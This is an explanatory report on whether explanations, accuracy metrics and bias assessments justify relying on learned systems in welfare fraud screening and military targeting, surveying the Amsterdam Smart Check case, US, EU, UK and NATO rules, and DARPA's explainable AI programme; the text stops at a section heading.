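# Explanations, performance metrics and bias assessment as grounds for trusting machine learning in government and military use

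## What it means to rely on a learned system

A learned system is software that gets its behaviour from data. Programmers choose the general form of a calculation, and a machine-learning procedure sets the numbers in it by working through examples, without anyone writing out the rules that connect inputs to outputs. Governments and armed forces use such systems to pick out benefit claims for checking, match faces, find possible targets in imagery and rank options for a commander. Most are decision-support systems, which give an operator a score, label or recommendation that the operator is free to accept or reject. Official rules commonly call for some mix of explanation, measured performance and bias assessment before anyone relies on the output. The value of each depends on how the system produces its output and what relying on that output involves.

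### From data to a label

Amsterdam's welfare office developed Smart Check, a system to select benefit applications for investigation. The city gave journalists its documents and code. Their analysis, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, describes the model in detail.

The city took its training examples from past investigations. Each example paired facts about an applicant with a label, "investigation worthy" or not. The training procedure computes a score for every example, compares the scores with the labels, adjusts the model to reduce the mismatch, and repeats these steps until they bring little further improvement. The finished model therefore reproduces what staff concluded, which may differ from what applicants had actually done. The city admitted that its labelling left room for subjective interpretation.

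Smart Check was an Explainable Boosting Machine, a type of model that gives each input its own curve and adds up the readings. In outline, leaving aside the extra terms for pairs of inputs that such models may contain, the calculation is

score = σ(b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅))

where the x's are 15 facts about the application, the f's are the curves that came out of training, b is a starting value, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1. Take an applicant with invented figures. The starting value is −0.9, earlier benefits add 0.6, assets add 0.5, the housing situation adds 0.3 and everything else adds nothing. The total is 0.5 and the score is 0.62.

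Amsterdam sent every application that scored above 0.56 for further investigation. That cut-off is the threshold, and it turns a score into a label. Without the 0.3 for housing, the invented applicant would score 0.55 and would not be investigated further. People choose the threshold, and they can base it on a fixed score or on rank. Lighthouse Reports found that Rotterdam computed a score from 315 inputs, ranked the city's welfare recipients by it and referred the top 10 percent. A cut-off by rank keeps the investigators' workload steady, but whether a person is referred then depends on how everyone else scored.

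A score of 0.56 usually does not mean a 56 percent chance. In Amsterdam, more than half of the training examples carried the "investigation worthy" label, but caseworkers using the old process flagged only about 7 percent of beneficiaries. A model trained on those examples will tend to score beneficiaries too high. Calibration, meaning how closely scores match real frequencies, has to be measured separately.

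Analysts also use learned systems to search satellite or drone images for vehicles. People mark the vehicles in many images, and a model is trained on those marks. Given a new image, the model proposes boxes around possible vehicles and scores each one, and the software displays the boxes that score above a threshold. The American military's Maven Smart System applies computer vision to target identification in this general way. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), US Central Command reportedly used it extensively in the war against Iran. A low threshold fills the screen with boxes around sheds and boulders, but with a high one the software may not display a box for a half-hidden launcher, so the analyst has no recommendation to reject.

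### Why nobody can read the reasons off a large model

With a printout of Smart Check's curves, a caseworker could retrace an applicant's score and see, for example, that housing had pushed it over the threshold. Smart Check is therefore an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough that its own workings serve as the explanation. But a curve shows only how much a fact added to the score, not whether the pattern behind it reflects applicants' conduct or the habits of the caseworkers who supplied the labels.

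A large image model cannot be read in this way. Its input is a grid of pixel values, often millions of them. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds them up, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums and passes the results on. The model can have millions of weights or far more. An engineer with access can print every weight and every intermediate result, but the effect of one pixel depends on the others, and most individual weights do not correspond to anything an analyst could name. Where the model does respond to something like a gun barrel, the response is usually spread over many numbers that serve other purposes as well. The printout would therefore be a complete record of how the model produced its output, but it would be of no use to someone who wants to know why there is a box around a particular shape.

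For such models, engineers instead use a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate procedure produces afterward. It might shade the pixels that most affected the score. Because the procedure is separate from the model, its explanation can misdescribe the model even when the model is right about the image. Interpretable models do not carry this particular risk.

### Trust and reliance

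People often say that an explanation or a test result makes users "trust" a system. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and could harm them. Reliance is an act, so a caseworker relies on Smart Check when she opens an investigation because of its label, whatever she thinks of the software.

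Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. Lee and See point out that operators may trust a system and intend to use it, yet lack the time to engage it. People also rely on systems they doubt. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) were openly sceptical of AI answers, especially in mathematics, but used them because nobody else was available at two in the morning. A caseworker with a backlog and a deadline is in a fairly similar position. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review the experimental literature and conclude that measuring trust does not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. A staff survey that reports high confidence in a new tool is therefore weak evidence that the staff use it well.

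Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A caseworker who follows up a sound flag and closes a mistaken one has relied on the system appropriately both times. This is difficult because the operator does not know in advance which outputs are wrong. Suppose that 95 of 100 boxes on an analyst's screen really contain vehicles. An analyst who accepts them all is right 95 times but also accepts the five errors. Raees and Papangelis observe that accepting everything in such cases is mere compliance. A colleague who overrides ten boxes on a hunch, two of them rightly, corrects two errors but creates eight, and so is right only 89 times. Neither analyst has a way to tell which boxes are wrong, and much of the dispute over explanations, metrics and bias assessments is about whether they provide one.

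Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, divide it into errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong output, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. A caseworker makes an error of commission when she investigates a wrongly flagged applicant even though the file already answers every question. An analyst makes an error of omission when he misses a target because he skipped the part of an image where the system had marked nothing.

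Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. For example, an analyst might see the detector mistake a bus for a launcher and then ignore its detections for the rest of the shift.

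Military history has deadly examples of both errors, though they involve older automated systems that, as far as the accounts show, were not learned. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries twice misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita trace this partly to crews whose training and doctrine had taught them to trust the system without question. In 1988, the Aegis system aboard the USS Vincennes correctly showed a civilian airliner climbing, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. This fits the definition of aversion only if the crew rejected the system's information, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write. The 2024 brief instead describes a crew that did not seem to recognise the information under extreme stress.

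The same difficulty arises in experiments. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin asked people to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, showed them advice, and recorded whether they changed their answers. The researchers coded following wrong advice as automation bias and rejecting correct advice as algorithm aversion. This is a practical way to count errors, but it is looser than the definitions of those terms. Someone who follows a well-tested system on the one occasion when it fails may have given it the weight it deserved. As the researchers acknowledge, people may also reject correct advice simply because they feel sure of their first answer.

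### Three grounds and their questions

An official who wants to justify relying on a learned system can offer three kinds of grounds. An explanation is meant to show why the system gave a particular output. Performance metrics measure how often the system is right. A bias assessment checks whether its errors or outcomes differ systematically between groups of people or conditions of use.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes explanations, performance metrics and bias assessment among the characteristics of trustworthy AI in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), alongside others such as security and privacy. NIST uses "explainability" for how a system reached a decision and "interpretability" for why it did so and what the output means to the user, while officials and vendors tend to call both "explanation".

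The grounds also differ in scale, which causes much confusion. An explanation usually concerns one output, a metric describes a whole collection of outputs, and a bias assessment compares parts of that collection. A detector that gives the right answer on 950 of 1,000 test images is 95 percent accurate overall. But if 900 of the images show desert and 100 show snow, it could be right on 882 of the desert images and only 68 of the snowy ones. The overall figure would then badly mislead a unit deploying to the Arctic.

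Amsterdam's experience shows that an explainable model can still perform poorly and treat groups unequally. The city chose a model whose workings people could read to select applications for investigation, and it did better than most on explanation. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them warranted. According to Lighthouse Reports, investigations mostly increased during a live pilot in 2023, while the chance of finding an application that deserved one barely changed from the old process. Women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and applicants with Dutch nationality were more likely to be than those without. The city shelved the system that November.

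Reading the model could not have revealed the disparity, because none of its 15 inputs recorded gender or nationality. Even a perfectly accurate explanation of a single flag would have mentioned neither. The disparity came to light only when the city sorted the outcomes by group. NIST notes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or fair, but that these qualities are hard to establish in an opaque one. Explanations are therefore useful even where they are not sufficient on their own. NIST treats validity and reliability as the foundation for the other characteristics of trustworthiness, so a system without both cannot be trustworthy.

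### Who needs grounds, and for what

Developers want to find and repair faults, so they can use technical explanations that would only slow an operator down. Testers have to predict how well the system will work in use, so they need performance figures from realistic cases, with results for snow and desert reported separately.

The operator has a single case to judge and little time. She can use the system's general accuracy to decide how wary to be overall, but she has no sign that this particular output is one of the bad ones. Several people may also share her role. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city's official description of Smart Check, provides for one employee to check whether a flagged application merits investigation, a second to investigate and a third to decide on the benefit. Each of them could catch an error, or could assume that a colleague already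 has.

Commanders and senior officials rarely see individual outputs, but they decide whether a system is used and under what limits. CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their forces may use decision-support systems. It also recommends that operators train on the systems' capabilities and limitations, and that those involved in lethal operations be formally qualified. For a commander, evidence about where a system performs poorly is more useful than an explanation of a single output.

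Auditors need records, code, and outcomes by group so that they can check everyone else's claims. They also need to know how old a claim is. The city last changed its register entry for Smart Check in September 2025. The entry marks the system as out of use, but still lists among its advantages that the model judges applications better than staff do and treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics, even though the pilot had produced evidence against both claims two years earlier.

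Average performance figures are least useful to the people a system judges. An applicant who has been wrongly flagged gains nothing from hearing that the system is usually right. Dutch authorities stress that a flag does not decide the outcome. In the Algorithm Register's *reexamining benefit recipients* entry, the risk score only selects people for an interview, and an employee judges the right to a benefit. But being selected is itself a burden, since investigators in Amsterdam can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. To contest that treatment, an applicant needs to know what the officials did with the score as well as how the model computed it. Research on explainable AI seldom covers the officials' part, according to *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, a case study of a black-box fraud model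 in a large Dutch city. People close to a vehicle that a detector has marked are in an even worse position. They get no letter and no chance to object, so any protection has to come from the testers, operators and commanders who act beforehand.

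## What official rules require

Official rules on AI almost always call for testing, and most call for some attention to bias. Their demands for explanation vary far more. A rule may require that operators be able to understand the system, that an agency give reasons to the person it has judged, or only that the system be "transparent", without specifying who has to understand what.

NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips et al., 2021) proposes that a system should give reasons for its outputs, that the people who receive these reasons should be able to understand them, and that the reasons should correctly reflect how the system reached the output. It also proposes that the system should operate only in the conditions its designers built it for, and only when it has enough confidence in its output. A system can easily give reasons that are false or unreadable,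 but giving correct ones is harder. Researchers usually use the term "faithfulness" for the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output. An explanation can be faithful even when the output is wrong, as when a caseworker learns, correctly, that a flag came from an outdated address. NIST's principles are non-binding, but they are a useful standard for assessing binding rules, which seldom mention faithfulness.

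### American civilian agencies

The main rule for American civilian agencies is the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a White House memorandum usually called M-25-21. Its strictest duties apply to high-impact uses of AI, which are those where the output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as civil rights, access to government services, health or public safety.

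Human review of the output before a decision does not take a system out of the high-impact category. An agency may, however, conclude that the output is only one of several considerations and so not a principal basis for the decision. That would be the obvious argument for a federal system that worked like Smart Check, whose flags lead staff to investigate. M-25-21 makes the argument harder by listing uses that are presumed to be high-impact, including detecting fraud against government services and face matching by law enforcement. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must say so in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can reverse that finding.

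Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document seven minimum practices for their high-impact uses. They must safely stop using any AI that does not comply.

Two of the practices come before deployment. The agency must test the system and plan how to reduce its risks, basing both on the outcomes it expects in real use. If the agency has no access to the model or the data, it can query the system and study the answers, or give the vendor test cases and collect the results. It must also complete an impact assessment, which compares the expected benefit with the existing process, describes the data, and covers possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The assessment also includes costs and a schedule for reassessment. An agency reviewer who did not help develop the system comments on the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.

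The other five practices concern the system in use. The agency must monitor it for adverse effects and changes in performance, train operators on that particular system, and provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. It must give people affected by decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". It must also let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

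Performance is the best developed of the three grounds here, but M-25-21 names no metric and sets no minimum accuracy. Agencies must have a plan to discontinue a system that is not performing "at an appropriate level", but they decide that level themselves. An agency could therefore measure and record a high error rate and have an official accept the risk.

None of the seven practices requires an explanation of an output. Under a different part of M-25-21, agencies' internal policies on data and computing should aim to advance the use of models that are "inherently more explainable, where possible". This favours interpretable models over post-hoc explanations, but it is an aspiration, so an agency that buys an opaque model does not breach it.

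A chief AI officer may waive any of the minimum practices for a specific system after finding in writing that compliance would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must generally publish a summary. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them, although agencies should still apply the practices where practicable. This exemption matters because a pilot may be the first time a system judges real people. Amsterdam, for example, learned during a live pilot how Smart Check treated different groups of applicants.

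Agencies can also write and loosen their own rules. In September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security revised its internal AI directive. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the chief AI officer may now waive any of the directive's requirements, including its list of prohibited uses, as long as the exception complies with the law and government-wide policy. The directive still forbids staff to rely solely on AI outputs when making arrests or denying benefits, but the officer can now waive that prohibition too.

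M-25-21 does not apply to national security systems, a legal category that broadly covers systems for intelligence work, command and control, and weapons. The Maven Smart System almost certainly falls into this category. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the minimum practices for their other systems, though the budget office encourages them to follow the practices. The Pentagon has no such general exemption, so M-25-21 would cover a model that screens applicants for its civilian jobs.

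The people a system judges cannot enforce any of this. M-25-21 governs the agencies' own conduct and expressly creates no rights for the public.

### What changed from 2024

M-25-21 replaced the Office of Management and Budget's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10. M-24-10 separated "safety-impacting" from "rights-impacting" AI and added duties for the latter. These included most of the duties on explanation and discrimination, and M-25-21 kept few of them unchanged.

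| Duty | M-24-10 | M-25-21 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of an adverse decision | Required, with contact details and any right of appeal | No such duty | Dropped |
| Explanation to the person affected | Compliance with existing duties to explain, plus advice on content | No such clause | Dropped; duties in other laws remain |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable, with other human oversight if no appeal is possible | Required when appropriate | Kept, slightly weaker |
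| Opting out in favour of a human | Required where practicable, but not for fraud detection | Only in pilots, when possible | Dropped for regular use |
| Plain-language public documentation | Required | Public inventory of AI uses only | Weakened |
| Record of data on protected classes | Required | Required when applicable | Kept |
| Check for proxies, meaning inputs that stand in for a protected trait | Recommended | No such clause | Dropped |
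| Comparison of performance across demographic groups | Required, in a real-world context | No such clause | Dropped |
| Mitigation of discrimination | Required for disparities that cause unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or reduce equity | Description of planned measures against negative impacts such as unlawful discrimination | Weakened |
| Monitoring for discrimination | A specific duty | Part of monitoring for adverse impacts, including possible breaches of civil rights law | Weakened |
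| Ending use when mitigation fails | A specific duty for discrimination | A general duty for any risk | Kept in general form |

The end of M-24-10 affected explanations to the public less than the table might suggest, because the memorandum never created a general right to an explanation. It told agencies to follow whatever duties to explain they already had under other laws, and those duties still apply. A useful footnote on what a good explanation would contain was lost, however. The footnote acknowledged that an exact account of a machine-learning output may not be technically feasible. It advised agencies to describe the data behind the decision, the design of the system and the wider process in which officials used it, and to explain riskier decisions more fully. It also called for explanations to be "technologically valid", which is about as close as either memorandum comes to addressing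 faithfulness.

The loss of notice is probably more serious. Someone who does not know that an agency used AI has no reason to ask how it worked, and may not realise there is anything to contest. People still have a formal right to human review, but it is much less useful to a benefit claimant who has received only an ordinary refusal letter.

M-24-10 would have required an American agency with a similar system to compare the system's accuracy across demographic groups, the kind of comparison that exposed bias in Smart Check. M-25-21 drops this requirement. It keeps a duty to record data on protected classes, but that would not have revealed the bias in Smart Check, because the model used neither gender nor nationality. Agencies must also still document possible effects on civil rights. A conscientious agency might run the same comparison to do this, but it could also comply with a few paragraphs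 of prose. The 2025 memorandum also describes discrimination more narrowly in its list of sources of risk. The 2024 list included outputs that "have a discriminatory effect", while the 2025 list refers to outputs that discriminate "on the basis of a protected characteristic", which a model with no such characteristic among its inputs may appear not to do.

The performance requirements also became looser. M-24-10 required agencies to test systems under conditions that matched actual use as closely as possible, and not to use a system unless the results demonstrated its benefits. It also required human review, with new testing, at least once a year. The current text requires periodic review "where feasible". M-24-10 defined automation bias and required training to combat it, while the current text requires training but doesn't mention automation bias. An option to send feedback has replaced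 mandatory consultation with affected communities.

The shorter list can be defended. The 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, describes its practices as proportionate to risk and easier to implement, and an agency that spends less effort on paperwork could in principle spend more on testing. The waiver standard also stayed almost the same, so the new rule still limits when agencies can skip the required practices. But the memorandum mostly removed duties that produced evidence for people outside the agency, and it does not require agencies to replace that evidence with better tests.

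### Weapons and other defence systems

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. None of them includes the word "explainable". The closest is the traceable principle, which requires that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology and that its methods, data sources and documentation be transparent and auditable. This requires general knowledge of the system, but does not require that a targeting officer be given a reason for any particular output.

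The reliable principle requires testing within "explicit, well-defined uses" throughout a system's life, and the equitable principle requires "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias". The principles leave the amount of testing, the choice of metric and the definition of bias to later policy. In May 2021 the department added six tenets for implementing them, covering governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition lifecycle, the validation of requirements, the wider AI ecosystem and the workforce. Under the tenet on warfighter trust, the department would earn that trust through training, testing, real-time monitoring, measures of the algorithm's confidence and user feedback. The list does not include explanations of outputs, so the Pentagon was relying mainly on performance evidence.

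Weapons are subject to a firmer rule, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which applies across the department, from the military services to the combatant commands. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Weapons must go through rigorous verification and realistic operational testing, including tests against an adversary who adapts, and their controls must be readily understandable to trained operators. The ethical principles do not mention explanation, but the directive requires designers to use technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. Personnel might learn to do this from documentation and training, so the machine need not explain its own outputs.

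The directive's strictest safeguard is a review by senior officials before development begins. Toh (2025) points out in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* that it applies only to autonomous weapons, meaning those that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A system that finds possible targets in imagery and leaves the rest to an analyst does not meet that definition, even when the analyst accepts nearly everything it proposes. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. Adopting that view would bring much of what this software does under the directive.

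Officials can waive the directive's safeguards, but Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requires the Pentagon to report waivers to the congressional defence committees. Toh notes that each report must describe the weapons concerned, the reasons for the waiver and its expected duration, but that the law does not restrict waivers.

The directive may also change soon, or may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 the president signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in the national security enterprise. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, which ended on 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and requires a review every year after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's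 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. In a letter that DefenseScoop quotes, Senator Ruben Gallego warned that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians. The administration justifies annual revision by arguing that AI capabilities change too quickly for a fixed text. This is true, but it supports tightening the rules as much as relaxing them.

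### Intelligence agencies

Section 6602 of the same authorization act, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), requires the head of every intelligence agency to track and evaluate the performance of its AI. It lists "efficacy, safety, fairness, transparency, accountability, appropriateness, lawfulness, and trustworthiness". Section 6603, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, uses almost the same list for testing standards. The intelligence community's chief AI officer, or another official designated by the Director of National Intelligence, must set these standards in proportion to risk and include benchmarks for common uses such as machine translation and object detection.

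The law covers performance under "efficacy" and bias under "fairness." "Transparency" might include explanation, but neither section defines any of the eight terms, so an agency could probably satisfy the transparency requirement with good documentation. Neither section sets a minimum score or a date for the standards. An earlier provision that the two sections amend is more specific about performance. That provision, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, calls for guidelines on how agencies document their performance objectives, hold contractors to them, and decide when to retrain or retire a model.

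These duties also apply unevenly. The intelligence community's general AI policy, ODNI's *ICD 505*, mostly exempts free public AI tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. Section 6603 extends the community's policies, as far as possible, to publicly available models that agencies host in classified environments. An analyst who asks a public chatbot an unclassified question may therefore be working under different rules from one who uses the same model on a classified network. Section 6603 also states that it gives no authority to make a vendor alter a model "to favor a particular viewpoint". Toh connects this clause with the administration's campaign against "woke AI" in federal procurement. A cautious official might read the clause as a reason to avoid testing for errors that fall unequally on different groups, although it does not forbid such tests.

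Toh calls the statutory framework threadbare compared with the 2024 national security guidance, which required agencies to consider unlawful discrimination and possible failure modes and provided for independent review. The guidance also allowed generous waivers, which made it less strict than its list of duties suggests. NSPM-11 has since rescinded and replaced the memorandum behind the guidance, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). Sections 6602 and 6603 are vaguer than the guidance, but they remain because a president cannot repeal a statute by memorandum.

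### Europe, Britain and NATO

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further on explanation than any of the American rules, at least for civilian uses. Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation that deploys it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must state its accuracy, its known risks and, when appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. They must also describe any feature that produces information to help explain the system's output, though the developer need not build one.

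Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and that they remain aware of automation bias. Other articles require appropriate accuracy and require that training data be examined for possible bias. The Act therefore covers all three grounds, though words such as "appropriate" leave much of the detail to technical standards and regulators.

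Under Article 86, a person subject to a decision based on the output of most kinds of listed high-risk system can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A wrongly flagged benefit claimant needs this kind of explanation, but a claimant whom a model merely selects for investigation might first have to establish that the selection was a decision of this kind. EU or national law can also create exceptions, and the article does not set a test for whether the explanations are faithful.

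These protections are not yet fully in force. Legislators have postponed the high-risk duties, including Articles 13 and 14, to December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and policing, and to August 2028 for AI in products that existing safety laws regulate. The Act also excludes systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a police force uses the same face-matching software as an army, the Act covers only the police use.

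European armed forces therefore depend on national rules and shared principles. The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), turns five ethical principles from 2022 into directions for the ministry's staff. The principles require that systems be demonstrably reliable, that bias and harm be actively mitigated, and that relevant individuals appropriately understand the systems and their outputs. The design must explicitly include the means of achieving that understanding. This requirement is stronger than the Pentagon's traceable principle because it mentions outputs and must be met at the design stage. However, JSP 936 is internal policy, so outsiders cannot enforce it.

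In 2021 the NATO allies agreed on six principles of responsible use. Unusually among the military texts, one of them has explainability in its name, but it requires only that applications be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with procedures for review and validation. Separate principles cover reliability and the reduction of unintended bias. The United States launched a similar text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It calls for rigorous testing, steps against unintended bias, documentation that defence personnel can audit, and training that helps users avoid automation bias, but it is not legally binding. None of these military texts provides for any explanation to the people a system identifies as targets.

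| Rule | Grounds required | Binding force | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Performance; civil rights impacts, without a comparison of groups; explainable models only as an aim | Mandatory for federal agencies; no rights for the public | Waivers, pilots, national security systems, intelligence agencies |
| Pentagon principles (2020) and tenets (2021) | Performance; reduction of unintended bias; general understanding of the technology | Department policy | Broad wording, with details left to later policy |
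| Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Performance in realistic tests; understandable controls; technology that personnel can explain | Mandatory within the department | Waivers; senior review mainly for autonomous weapons; revision ordered in 2026 |
| Sections 6602 and 6603 | Efficacy, fairness and transparency, all undefined | Statute | Intelligence agencies only; no pass mark |
| EU AI Act | All three, plus explanations for affected people | Law | Exclusively military, defence and national security uses; high-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
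| JSP 936 | Performance, bias mitigation and understanding of outputs | Mandatory internal policy | No rights for outsiders |
| NATO principles | All three, in general terms | Political commitment | Details left to NATO and national procedures |
| Political Declaration | Performance, reduction of bias and auditable documentation | Political commitment | Endorsing states only |
| NIST's four principles | Explanation, including its accuracy | Voluntary guidance | No duty on any agency |

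## What explanations are meant to deliver to operators

Official rules often require operators to understand a learned system, but they seldom specify how that understanding should improve a decision. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) spent four years on this question. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the theory behind the work, which is that an explanation should give the operator a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves. A good mental model lets the operator predict when the system will fail, and so know when to rely on it.

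### From an explanation to a better decision

A vehicle detector trained on images of a sunny desert might come to depend on the dark shadow beside each vehicle. If a post-hoc explanation highlights that shadow in one image after another, an analyst may conclude that the detector responds to shadows of a certain shape and expect it to mistake boulders for vehicles when the sun is low. She would then recheck every detection on rocky ground and accept the rest.

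Suppose again that 95 of the 100 boxes on the analyst's screen really contain vehicles, and that four of the five errors are among the 20 boxes on rocky ground. If she rechecks only those 20 and judges them all correctly, she will be right about 99 of the 100 boxes.

For this to work, the explanation has to be faithful, or the analyst will learn the wrong things about the detector. She also has to understand the shading and notice the pattern across images. Researchers can rate an explanation against fixed criteria or ask users whether it satisfied them, but a false explanation may satisfy people as well as a true one. They learn more by having the analyst write down how she thinks the detector works and scoring her account against what its engineers know.

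An operator's understanding of the detector must also hold for images she has not seen. Researchers can test this by showing her new images and asking what the detector will do before they reveal its output. But someone who can predict an output may still not know whether it is right. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (Turek, 2021) describes an algorithm that looked for collapsed lungs in medical images and justified its answers by pointing to similar examples. In a user study, radiologists could predict the algorithm's answers better than they could predict the condition itself. This is a good result for someone testing the algorithm, but it does not ensure that a patient gets the right diagnosis. Researchers therefore also have to ask users whether each output is correct.

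An analyst who correctly suspects an error still needs the time and authority to act on her doubt, and usually another source of information. If she has no second image of the boulder, she can only guess. Testing whether an explanation helps means comparing the decisions people make with and without it, counting the system's correct and incorrect outputs separately. An explanation that made her suspicious of everything would catch errors, but it would also lead her to reject many real vehicles.

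### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA called for proposals in August 2016. Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* (2016) quotes the call's main example, an intelligence analyst who "needs to understand why the algorithm has recommended certain activity". The programme ran from May 2017 until 2021. It was meant for non-experts who use AI, a point Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow stresses in a talk summarised in *Explainability in Focus*.

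Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed the questions such a user might ask a system, including "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?" The user might also ask why the system did not do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails and how to correct an error. Only the questions about why it did one thing rather than another concern a single output. The others concern the system's behaviour across many cases, so an explanation of one box on one image can answer them only indirectly.

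DARPA chose two problem areas, data analytics and autonomy. In data analytics, an analyst receives recommendations from software that searches large collections of images, video and text, and needs explanations to help decide which to report or pursue. Gunning and Aha note that such software often raises false alarms and that its data can change over time. In autonomy, an operator directs drones or other autonomous systems on a series of missions. The system explains its behaviour in a review after each mission, and the operator uses the explanation to decide which tasks to give it next.

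The developers followed three technical strategies. The first, deep explanation, changes a neural network, the layered model that most image software uses, so that it learns features people can name. A team at Raytheon BBN matched parts of a network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that the software could justify the label "bicycle" by mentioning them. The second strategy was to build interpretable models, for example from lists of rules or diagrams of cause and effect. In the third, model induction, researchers experiment on a finished model from the outside and infer a simpler one that approximates its behaviour.

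All three rested on an assumed trade-off between accuracy and explainability. DARPA illustrated it with a graph that put deep learning at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions, at the other. The graph was "notional", meaning that it showed expectations rather than measurements. DARPA hoped to develop more explainable methods that kept accuracy high.

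At least one result suggests that explanation need not reduce accuracy. Researchers at Berkeley used a technique that locates the evidence behind an image label to check whether the model was relying on the right part of the image. According to Turek, this raised accuracy from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on a set of aircraft images and from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on birds. The network itself remained opaque, however, so the result does not show that an interpretable model would have been as accurate.

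Eleven teams built systems, and a twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, worked on the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory oversaw the evaluation. Under its plan, people would do the same task with full explanations, with partial ones and with none, and also with a leading conventional system that could not produce explanations. The conventional system was important because a team might have made its model less accurate to make it explainable, and comparing that model with and without explanations would not have revealed the loss.

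In the first phase, the teams chose their own test problems, such as answering questions about photographs, driving in a simulator and playing the strategy game StarCraft II. These tasks are convenient because researchers know the right answer or can score the outcome, but they are fairly different from an intelligence analyst's work.

By 2021 about 12,700 people had taken part in the user studies. About 10,800 of them (85 percent) took part unsupervised, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video. Most of the evidence therefore probably comes from members of the public with little at stake.

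Turek, who managed the programme at the time, concluded from these studies that people preferred systems that explained their decisions, though this preference does not show that they used the systems well. He also concluded that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, that the mental effort of interpreting them could make performance worse, and that results could change over time. A single session may therefore not predict how an operator will behave after a month.

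The most encouraging conclusion in Turek's slides is that explanations help more when the AI is wrong, especially in unusual cases. The case for explanations depends on this. But operators have to read explanations of correct outputs too, and busy ones may stop reading. The slides also don't say how large the benefit is. Turek reports that letting users advise a self-driving car through written rules raised their trust well beyond what explanations alone achieved. The advice also made the car safer, which matters because greater trust in a car that was no safer would not have been a gain.

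### After-action review for AI

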